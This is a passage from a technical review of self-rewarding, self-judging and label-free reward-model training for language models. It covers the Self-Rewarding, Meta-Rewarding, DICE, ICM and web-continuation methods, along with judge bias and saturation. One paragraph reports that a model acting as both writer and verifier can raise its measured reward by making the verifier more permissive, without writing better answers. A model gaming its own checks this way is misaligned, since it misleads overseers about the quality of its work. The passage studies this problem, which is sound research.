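A common remedy is to train only on the pseudo-labels in which the model is most confident. This works if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Suppose the model labels 1,000 pairs. With 95% confidence, it picks the better answer in 650 pairs and a padded, worse answer in 150. It is less than 90% confident about the other 200 and gets 150 of them right. A filter set at 90% confidence keeps 800 labels, of which 650 are correct, so label accuracy rises from 80% to only 81%. The filter removes 50 errors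 along with 150 correct labels, and training on the 150 remaining errors reinforces the model's preference for padding.

The filter also weakens with each round. Self-training enlarges the gaps, so more pairs pass a fixed threshold without any new evidence about them.

### Self-judging assistants in 2024

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on a single model that acted as both assistant and judge. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples whose grades matched human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-graded answers became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preferred and rejected answers without a separate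 reward model.

Yuan and colleagues measured the model's performance as both judge and assistant. Its pairwise accuracy as a judge, measured against held-out human rankings, rose from 78.7% before self-training to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Over the same rounds, its win rate as an assistant against GPT-4 Turbo, evaluated by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%.

Judging accuracy rose even though the later rounds contained no new examples of grading, which is evidence against a strict reading of the fixed-point argument. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade. The gain is small, though, compared with the 13.6 points that the human-derived grading examples had already added. The held-out set also seems to contain only about 500 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about ±3.5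 points. The assistant's answers more than doubled in length, and its win rate did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning. The experiment stopped after three iterations, the first of which used only the initial human-derived data.

A few months later, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that such training levels off because it improves the model as an assistant but not as a judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the better one. They then used the preferred judgements to train the model as a judge. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each and trained the judge in only the first two.

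*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computes its reward score from a DPO-trained model's own probabilities instead of using a judging prompt. The score is $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the model before training. The method, DICE, samples 16 answers per prompt, ranks them by this score minus a length penalty, and runs DPO again on the best and the worst. It also mixes in pairs from the original labelled data.

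The table gives win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares an assistant's answers with reference answers. The rates are statistically corrected for answer length. They measure the assistant's performance, not its judge's.

| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Wu and colleagues) | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
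| Meta-rewarding, same model (Wu and colleagues) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| DICE, Zephyr-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 | – |
| DICE, Llama-3-8B (Chen and colleagues) | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 | – |
| Prompted self-judge, Zephyr-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 | – |
| Prompted self-judge, Llama-3-8B (Chen and colleagues) | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | – |

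With judge training, the Llama-3-8B-Instruct assistant's win rate rose 4.0 points in the last round, compared with 0.6 points without it. This fits the diagnosis, but the evidence is indirect because win rate does not measure the judge's accuracy. The meta-judge also favoured wordy judgements, so Wu and colleagues had to filter out the longest ones. They averaged 11 judgements per answer. In early tests, adding more left the correlation with human judgements unchanged or lowered it, as one would expect if averaging removes the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones.

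The fall in DICE's third round looks like errors building up, though repeated training on stale data is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trained only on its own data may keep reinforcing its current "belief". But when they trained Zephyr for two rounds on the original labelled pairs, with no self-labelling, the win rate dropped from 13.4% to 5.0%, so stale data can evidently damage an assistant even when the labels come from outside. The third round also reused the same prompts, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fresh prompts might have softened the fall. The results don't show whether the judge got worse, because they checked the reward score's accuracy only once, on 500 pairs from the first round, where it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time.

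### When a judge gives everything full marks

A judge can stop being useful without making new errors if it gives nearly every answer the same top score. *Correct Is Not Enough* by Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) reports an example. Their system, TraceLift, trains a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model then turns into code. Half of the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. The other half is a score for the quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the frozen model's success rate.

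In one variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the quality score by grading the reasoning against written criteria. Of 600 logged scores, 573 were the maximum, and the mean was 0.990 out of 1. If the scores were independent, both answers in a pair would get the maximum 91% of the time. The training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so a score they all share doesn't affect which one it favours.

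With the prompted judge, the finished system solved 51.5% of the coding problems, slightly fewer than the 52.3% it solved with no quality score. With a trained reward model instead of the judge, it solved 54.9%.

This judge had never trained on its own verdicts, so saturation can occur without a feedback loop. But saturation can make a feedback loop worse, because more answers score near the top of the scale as the assistant improves. Chen and colleagues suspected this when their prompted judge, which scored answers from 0 to 5, barely helped the stronger of their two models.

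Han and colleagues avoided the problem by training their reward model on comparisons between sound reasoning and copies in which a language model had planted an error. They knew which version was worse because they had asked for the error. On held-out mathematics problems built in the same way, the reward model ranked the sound version higher in 99% of pairs. Planting errors produces trusted labels with little effort, but only for the kinds of error that someone has thought to plant.

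### Later attempts to keep the judge accurate

Work since 2024 gives better evidence on whether a judge stays accurate over several rounds. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model judge single steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers, because steps are easier to judge. In their preliminary test, GPT-4o's agreement with human evaluation was 0.88 when it compared steps and 0.32 when it scored complete solutions. At each step, the model generates six continuations and compares them in pairs, and the best and worst become a training pair.

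On 500 held-out step comparisons, the judge with 7 billion parameters was 92.8% accurate before self-training and 91.6%, 92.0% and 92.2% accurate after the next three rounds. A judge with 72 billion parameters went from 95.6% to 95.8%, 95.2% and 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe an increasing trend in judging ability, but one percentage point is five comparisons, so both series are flat, as expected at a fixed point.

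The assistants' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks did rise, from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. More than half of the smaller model's gain comes from about six additional correct answers in two short contests, each of which counts as much in the average as a large benchmark. Even so, the results go against the idea that an assistant soon stops improving if its judge does. A judge that is right 92% of the time can still improve an assistant that does not yet produce the steps the judge identifies as good.

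Most of the judges' accuracy came from outside labels. Before training on grading examples, the two models scored 57.2% and 73.4%. The examples came from OpenAI's o1 and a separate reward model trained on labelled solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which these two sources agreed. For both models, and in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, outside grading data raised the judge's accuracy by 14 to 36 points, and later self-training changed it by between −0.6 and +3.0 points. Part of the initial jump must come from learning the format of the task. The held-out comparisons were selected the same way as the training examples, so they also leave out the cases on which o1 and the reward model disagreed.

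Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to improve the reward model more directly in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. Their method, SAVE, starts with a reward model trained on labelled preferences and keeps updating it while training an assistant. For each prompt, the current assistant writes a group of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, $R$, and uses an additional output to predict the average score for that prompt, $V$. Answers that score above $V$ become positive examples, and those below become negative ones. Early in training, a filter removes the answers with scores closest to $V$, then gradually lets them back in.

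The labels still come from the reward model, so an answer that it overrates for its padding lands among the positives. SAVE nevertheless differs from plain self-training in two useful ways. The answers come from the current assistant, so the reward model trains on the kind of output it has to score next. And the loss does more than widen gaps. If $C$ is the set of positive answers, the gradient for the score of answer $j$ in that set is

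$$\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{V}+\sum_{i\in C}e^{R_i}}-\frac{1}{|C|}.$$

When this is above zero, training lowers the score. With $V=0$ and two positive answers that score 3 and 1, a training step lowers the 3 and raises the 1. An answer that scores far above the rest because of a flaw in the reward model therefore loses some of its lead, although it stays a positive example. This may be part of why the method helps.

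Wang and colleagues found that the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The length-controlled win rate of assistants on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. The gain in accuracy is evidence that a reward model can learn something from its own scores, at least when it starts from labelled preferences. The gain is too small to show that the process could continue for long or would work without the labelled start.

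When one set of weights both writes and verifies answers, a training step can raise the measured reward by making the verifier more permissive, without improving the answers (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026). The paper's remedy is to keep training the verifier on a mix of examples with known labels and recent answers with pseudo-labels. The known labels give the verifier a standard that does not change as the model trains.

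### Why a judge's verdicts don't reveal its bias

If developers know that a judge likes long answers, they could try to estimate how much it likes them and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's verdicts alone can't provide the estimate. They model the log-odds that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa,$$

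where $\theta$ is an answer's true quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, $c$ is the judge's bias towards that feature, and $\kappa$ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$, for any number $\delta$. The two changes cancel, and every predicted verdict stays the same.

Suppose a judge that ignores the order of the answers prefers a long answer ($x=1$) to a short one ($x=0$) with log-odds of 1. The long answer could be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, the answers could be equally good and the bias toward length 1, or the short answer could be better by 1 and the bias 2. All three explanations fit equally well, however many comparisons we collect. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts by changing the assumed bias and refitting the qualities. The fit stayed the same to four decimal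 places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Software for removing bias still returns a number because it adds an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated across answers. It then counts as bias any part of an answer's apparent quality that goes together with length. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues made this assumption true by assembling answers from true and false statements and lengthening some of the answers with empty phrases. When Llama-3.1-8B judged them, a ranking without correction found on average only half of the five best answers, and further comparisons did not help. The corrected ranking found 82%.

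The assumption is false on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, because people tended to score longer summaries higher. The fitted coefficient was 0.79 per unit of standardised length, so a summary that is one unit longer than another and 0.5 ahead in apparent quality ends up 0.29 behind after the correction. Over 20 articles, the share of the truly best summaries that the ranking recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43, because the correction removed real quality along with any bias. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

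Length controls in self-training depend on similar assumptions. Chen and colleagues chose their penalty so that preferred and rejected answers had the same average length, which is reasonable only if better answers are not longer on average than worse ones. Without the penalty, preferred answers were 1,031 characters longer. In a one-round test on Zephyr without the old labelled pairs, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.4%. The assumption seems to have worked well for general instructions, though the benchmark also corrects for length and so favours methods that do the same. It would be a poor assumption for medical answers if thorough answers tend to be correct.

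Some biases can still be detected. A developer can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Since the order doesn't affect their quality, any change in the verdict reveals $\kappa$. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to length by writing the same content in a terse and a wordy version. If the two versions are equally good, the judge's preference between them measures $c$ directly, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise. The extra information comes from the person who guarantees that the versions are equally good.

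The size of the problem also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested 15 language models and found a strong preference for elaboration in several cheap judges and little or none in most of the strongest ones, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, though they tested some of these on only one to three sets of answers. A strong judge that doesn't favor longer answers may still have biases that nobody has thought to test for.

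Trusted labels can show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues apply a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each set size, but even with 40 it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time. The trusted labels can come from people or from a stronger judge that does not share the bias. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, removing the preference for length lowered recovery of the top two answers from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4's rankings themselves reward detail, so this result can't show whether the correction made the ranking worse by an expert's standard.

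## Reward models trained without labels that match human-labelled ones

Both arguments imply that a preference model trained without expert labels will perform worse than one trained with them. The strongest evidence against this comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues first published in June 2025. On two benchmarks with known answers, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models fine-tuned on the correct labels. On a third, they outperformed models trained on crowd workers' choices. A 2026 method that learns from ordinary web pages has also produced reward models that perform comparably to some supervised ones.

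### How ICM chooses labels

ICM works on statements that are either true or false, such as a claim that response A is more helpful than response B. It looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D).$$

The first term, $P(D)$, measures mutual predictability. For each statement $x_i$, the pretrained model reads all the other statements with their current labels and assigns a probability to the label $y_i$. Adding up the logarithms gives

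$$P(D)=\sum_i \log p\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\bigr).$$

The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise from the examples. The second term, $I(D)$, counts pairs of labels that contradict each other under a rule people wrote in advance. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency.

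Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. Statement 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statement 3 is that hacking unit tests (tricking the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 is the reverse. The table gives the score for four possible labellings. It uses the paper's starting value of 50 for $\alpha$, but the probabilities are invented for illustration.

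| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Assumed probability of each label | Contradictions, $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labelling in the first row scores higher than its exact reverse only because the model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty and correct code. This association corresponds to $b_i$ in the idealised version of ICM. The third row scores badly because the two pairs follow opposite patterns.

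The last row has the highest score, which is a problem. Labelling everything true creates a very easy pattern, and the penalty for contradictions is too small to outweigh it. (The count is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair once in each order.) Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step to repair them.

With 2,000 statements there are $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, too many to compare. ICM therefore uses a form of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse labelling early on to avoid getting stuck.

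1. Pick about eight statements, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another statement, which may already have a label. Unlabelled statements that share a rule with labelled ones get about 100 times the usual weight in the draw.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of all the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two statements and choose the one with the highest score.
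5. Keep the new labelling if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls to $10/(1+0.99\ln n)$ at step $n$. A change that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Because the repair comes before the decision to keep or reject, a correct new label can overturn wrong labels that contradict it.

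Every log-probability is negative, so adding a label lowers $P(D)$ unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. With a large $\alpha$, the search can reject most new labels. Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 for this reason, based on the speed of the search rather than labelled validation data. On average, the search took between two and four steps per label. The last stage is ordinary fine-tuning of the pretrained model on the labels the search found.

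### Crowd labels and correct answers

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For GSM8K, the model judges whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct, and for Alpaca it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The GSM8K results use a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the others use one with 70 billion.

| Benchmark | Human or reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
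|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct labels) | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct labels) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one crowd worker per pair) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

GSM8K is the strongest evidence against the claim. Correct labels are as good as an expert's, and the 1.1-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The pretrained model started at 48% when prompted without examples, so it had a lot of room to fall short. TruthfulQA is weaker evidence because its consistency groups came from the true labels.

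However, ICM matched the correct labels on GSM8K with a training set of 2,560 examples. Shrivastava and colleagues gained about 10 points from a larger set of reference labels, so a model trained on 2,560 correct labels still had a good deal to gain from more of them.

Alpaca is the only one of the three that concerns preferences between responses, and no expert took part in it. Each training label came from one person, and each test label is the majority vote of four. A majority vote removes many random errors but keeps the tastes that annotators share. If most of them liked long answers, a model that favored long answers would score higher on the test. The Alpaca result shows that a model trained without labels can predict a crowd's majority slightly better than one trained on single votes from a crowd, by about 23 of the 933 test comparisons.

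Reward models trained on single votes also improve with more votes, since the random errors average out. Shrivastava and colleagues gained about 10 points from a larger training set, including on Alpaca. If the same gain held in Wen and colleagues' set-up, the model trained on human votes would reach about 75%, well above ICM's 68%. ICM might improve with more data too, but neither group tried it on the larger set.

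Wen and colleagues initially doubted their results, so they repeated the search on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They can't rule out that Llama saw the benchmarks during pretraining. Llama scores near chance on GSM8K and Alpaca when prompted without examples, which makes simple memorisation less likely, but ICM could still draw out memorised material that such a prompt does not.

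### Why ICM's errors do less harm than random ones

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with sets of randomly perturbed labels of the same accuracy, using both as examples in prompts. ICM's labels did substantially better every time. This is surprising because ICM's mistakes come from the model's own associations, so they should follow a pattern, and patterned mistakes don't average out as random ones do. That suggests ICM's labels should train a worse model than equally accurate labels with random errors.

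The likely reason is that an Alpaca prompt holds only about 160 examples, too few for random flips to average out within each kind of comparison, and every flip makes the pattern harder to recognise. ICM's errors fit the pattern because they were already plausible to the model. Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. If this is right, the advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows and could eventually reverse, but Wen and colleagues ran the comparison only with prompts.

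Wen and colleagues also started the search on TruthfulQA with initial labels that were all wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. If those labels had determined which end of the scale meant "true", the search would have finished with a reversed labelling and accuracy far below 50%. The result fits the view that the model's associations with the wording set the direction.

The consistency rule matters most on Alpaca, where the search almost always gave every statement the same label without it, as in the last row of the four-statement table. Removing the rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. For preference models, whether the method works can therefore depend on a rule that contains no information about which response is better.

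ICM also depends on what the pretrained model knows. On TruthfulQA, its labels were moderately worse than correct ones with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and about as good with the larger model. ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun.

### Reward models for Claude

Academic benchmarks are small and public, so tests on a company's own preference data are more informative. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku and nearly 400,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. They labelled 6,000 of the comparisons with ICM, trained a reward model on those to label the rest, and then trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for a model trained on the human labels. A Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained against the final model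 won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart, as scored by a reward model built for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The revised version of the paper switched to Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 comparisons. A single example can run to thousands of tokens (pieces of words), and a prompt can't hold enough of them, so Wen and colleagues replaced prompting with fine-tuning. The model labels all the data, and the method splits the labelled data into groups. It then relabels each group with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the other groups, and repeats. When two labels contradict each other, it keeps the one with higher confidence.

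This is a form of self-training, but the model relabels each group after a round of training that leaves that group out. A label can therefore change when similar pairs in other groups don't support it. A preference for padding would survive because it would appear in every group.

The comparison depended heavily on the number of human labels. A reward model trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. When both reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs, the ICM one was still slightly ahead with Haiku but behind on average with Sonnet. The Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66% on two difficult parts of the evaluation, one on chat and one on mathematics, where most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

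If we take Anthropic's production labels as a stand-in for expert judgement, this is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the gap $A_E-A$ for a strong model. The gap favours human labels, and it appears when the stronger model is used with the larger labelled set. It may not last, since ICM's accuracy was still rising with the number of pairs. Wen and colleagues expect label-free training to outperform training on human labels once models know more than their human supervisors across the tasks of interest.

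The assistant trained against this less accurate reward model still matched the human-supervised assistant on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes, and the label-free one learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants.

The Opus model's scores could be biased in either direction. It presumably learned from human preferences much like those used to train the human-supervised assistant, which would bias the scores against ICM. But it also began as a pretrained Claude model and may share the associations that ICM relied on, which would bias them in ICM's favor. Fast learning is also ambiguous, because an assistant can quickly satisfy a reward that tracks something easy.

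People wrote the consistency rule and the task description, and they chose the prompts. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the project, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that ICM gives developers only limited control over the model, so it still needs a description or a written set of principles. They add that people should check whether the model has interpreted the principles as intended. On specialist questions, that check would require expert judgement.

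### Bootstrapped few-shot labelling

Shrivastava and colleagues found that most of ICM's benefit comes from a much simpler procedure called bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model first labels a sample of statements without seeing any examples. Eight of these statements, half labelled true and half false, then serve as examples in prompts for labelling a new sample. That round supplies 32 examples for the next. Between rounds, a consistency step takes each pair of opposite statements and labels the higher-scoring one true and the other false. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

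For prompting, this method recovered 83 to 100% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Even examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93%, presumably because they show the model what the task and the expected answers look like.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one point of prompting with correct labels, so matching correctly labelled prompts there is very weak evidence that a method works. GSM8K is a more demanding test, because random labels left accuracy at about 61% while 16 correctly labelled examples raised it to about 68%. Bootstrapping needed two rounds to make much difference on GSM8K.

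The simpler procedure also needs far less compute. To assign one label, ICM must recompute the probability of every label it has already assigned, so its compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 processors to label 256 examples with the larger Llama model. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples per prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore chose bootstrapping over ICM for their experiments.

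Attempts to repeat ICM itself have gone less well. Besides the drop on Alpaca from 75% to 46%, Shrivastava and colleagues saw label accuracy on the blog-post task peak at about 65% and then fall to 60%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. These results are a reason to doubt that the search is stable, but they weaken the main finding less, because simpler methods reach similar accuracy on the same data.

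Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching fewer than 3,000 correct labels on such benchmarks is not a demanding test. Canavan and colleagues point out that the benchmarks also suit label-free methods because true and false examples are about equally common, every question has a definite answer, and no feature is more prominent to the model than the intended one. Bootstrapping relies on the even split when it fills its prompts with equal numbers of each label. A developer can guarantee this split for comparisons by including each pair in both orders, but nobody knows the right proportion in advance for rare faults in code.

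### Moral judgements as an independent test

Independent work on moral judgements supports ICM more strongly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd opinions on questions such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice. They used four open pretrained models, and ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with each. For three of the models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human ones. The paper describes the human-label baseline as starting from chat models, while the ICM version started from pretrained models, so the labels may not have been the only difference.

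Alizadeh and colleagues also tested ICM on ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios. On commonsense items, its labels were 86% accurate with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 96% accurate with Mistral-7B. On utilitarian items, they were only 60% accurate with either model. These items ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, such as a game that makes a younger brother laugh or one that tires him out enough to nap. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Of the four kinds of item they tested, only the utilitarian ones require comparing two options, which is also what a preference model has to do.

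Neither benchmark tests agreement with experts. Norm Bank records what crowd workers thought, and ETHICS excludes items on which its annotators disagreed too much. In related work, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to generate examples that steer a model towards a particular group's values. People choose the group, and that choice carries much of the information about whose preferences the model should learn.

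*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours across contexts. Coherent behaviours have short descriptions under the pretrained model, so maximising coherence favours simple explanations of the data. The paper proves that self-improvement works when the pretrained model's prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. This condition is a version of the strong prior knowledge that Ben-David and colleagues require for a large reduction in the number of labels needed, and it also explains why success on school mathematics need not carry over to judgements that rarely appear in writing. The paper calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

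### Learning from the true continuation of a web page

A reward model can also learn from text that contains no responses to compare. In reward-based scaling, which Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, introduced, the training data are web pages about mathematics. The method joins the pages into a long stream, cuts it into chunks of 1,536 tokens, and splits each chunk into a prompt $p_i$ of 512 tokens and a continuation $r_i$ of 1,024. Within a batch of $B$ chunks, the true continuation of each prompt counts as the preferred response and the other $B-1$ continuations count as rejected ones. If $s(p,r)$ is the reward model's score, the loss is

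$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\sigma\bigl(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\bigr).$$

This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a new source of labels. An extra term penalises large scores of either sign. Without it, picking the top-scoring answer gave worse results as the number of candidates grew, because a few bad answers received extreme scores.

One page in the data has a problem about finding the height of a room whose floor is 24 by 48 feet and whose longest diagonal is 56 feet. If the page is split just after the question, the reward model learns to score the text that gives the answer, 16 feet, above a passage about optics from elsewhere in the batch. Its training does not include an otherwise identical version with the wrong answer, 18 feet.

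Reversing every score would rank the true continuations last and raise the loss, so the human-written text determines which end of the scale is better. Objectives that reward only confidence or consistency lack this safeguard, because reversing the scores leaves their loss unchanged. It remains uncertain whether the model learns the concept experts care about, because it is trained to recognise text that follows on from a prompt, and experts want more from an answer than that.

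Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks. In batches of 32, these yield roughly 220,000 comparisons without any labelling. The next table shows how many percentage points training added to the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each figure is the highest point on its learning curve.

| Part of the benchmark | Batches of 8 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 |
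|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +1.0 | +6.7 | +7.7 |
| Mathematics | +9.6 | +10.7 | +16.1 |
| Safety | +3.4 | +8.3 | +5.4 |
| Other subjects | +0.6 | +7.7 | +7.4 |

The model read only mathematical pages but surprisingly also improved outside mathematics, which suggests that a label-free signal can be useful beyond the domain where it was collected. The gains outside mathematics levelled off beyond a batch size of 16, while the gain in mathematics kept growing. Larger batches added comparisons per chunk but no text, so the plateau doesn't show whether more text would help.

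The figures are somewhat optimistic because choosing the highest point on each curve uses RewardBench's labels. Most items in RewardBench 2 require choosing the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. Across five random starts, the untrained model averaged about 26%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 30%. The overall gain of 7.7 points is larger than this uncertainty, but it leaves the model at only 36.2%.

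The models trained without labels look weaker when judged by absolute scores than by gains. The table compares them with supervised models of similar size on RewardBench 2, using the leaderboard scores that Fan and colleagues list. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the first three rows were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Starting model, trained without labels | Score | Supervised model | Score |
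|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | Skywork-VL-Reward-7B | 68.8 |

The best label-free model came fifth among eleven models with 7 billion parameters, ahead of several older supervised ones, but a Skywork model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored higher, at 61.3. The two Qwen models had been instruction-tuned before Fan and colleagues trained them, so part of their score probably comes from earlier human feedback. The two Llama models had not been instruction-tuned and scored far lower.

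These gaps of 12 to 38 points show that the gain of 7.7 points does not bring label-free models level with current supervised reward models. But the gaps don't isolate the effect of expert labels, because the Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on over a hundred times as many comparisons as the label-free ones, and their labels came from both people and models.

Fan and colleagues base their claim of parity mainly on how much the reward models improve an assistant. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant against their 7-billion-parameter label-free reward model, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. Two supervised Skywork reward models raised it to 41.9% and 43.9%. With a control reward model, the same Qwen model with an untrained scoring layer, the assistant still reached 39.9%. About 13 of the 15 points therefore came without any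 reward learning, which makes this experiment a weak test of whether one reward model is as good as another. An 8-billion-parameter assistant started at 42.3% on the same problems and reached 43.7% with the label-free reward model and 44.7% and 46.5% with the supervised ones.

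## What is learned when another feature is more salient than the wanted one

Pretrained models already picked out the wanted concept easily on the benchmarks where label-free training did well. If the argument about unlabelled comparisons is right, label-free training should fail when a model picks out something else more easily. Several groups have built data sets to test this.

### Poems about the sun

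Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The search may still have found a clear pattern, because labels based on the model's own standard for a good poem can be consistent and easy to predict from one another. But if that standard has nothing to do with the sun, half the labels will be wrong, and more poems would only repeat the pattern. In principle the pairs contain a hint, since a word rarely appears in exactly one poem of every pair. Even a learner that detected the word couldn't determine which poem to prefer, though, because someone who hated poems about the sun could have supplied the same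 pairs.

A few labels would be enough to identify the right rule. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated features that, like the sun, appear in only one poem of each pair. For each feature, the better poem could be the one with it or the one without it, which makes 2,000 possible rules. Each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so about two remain after ten labels, and the chance that any remain after 20 is about 0.2%.

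### Contrast-Consistent Search

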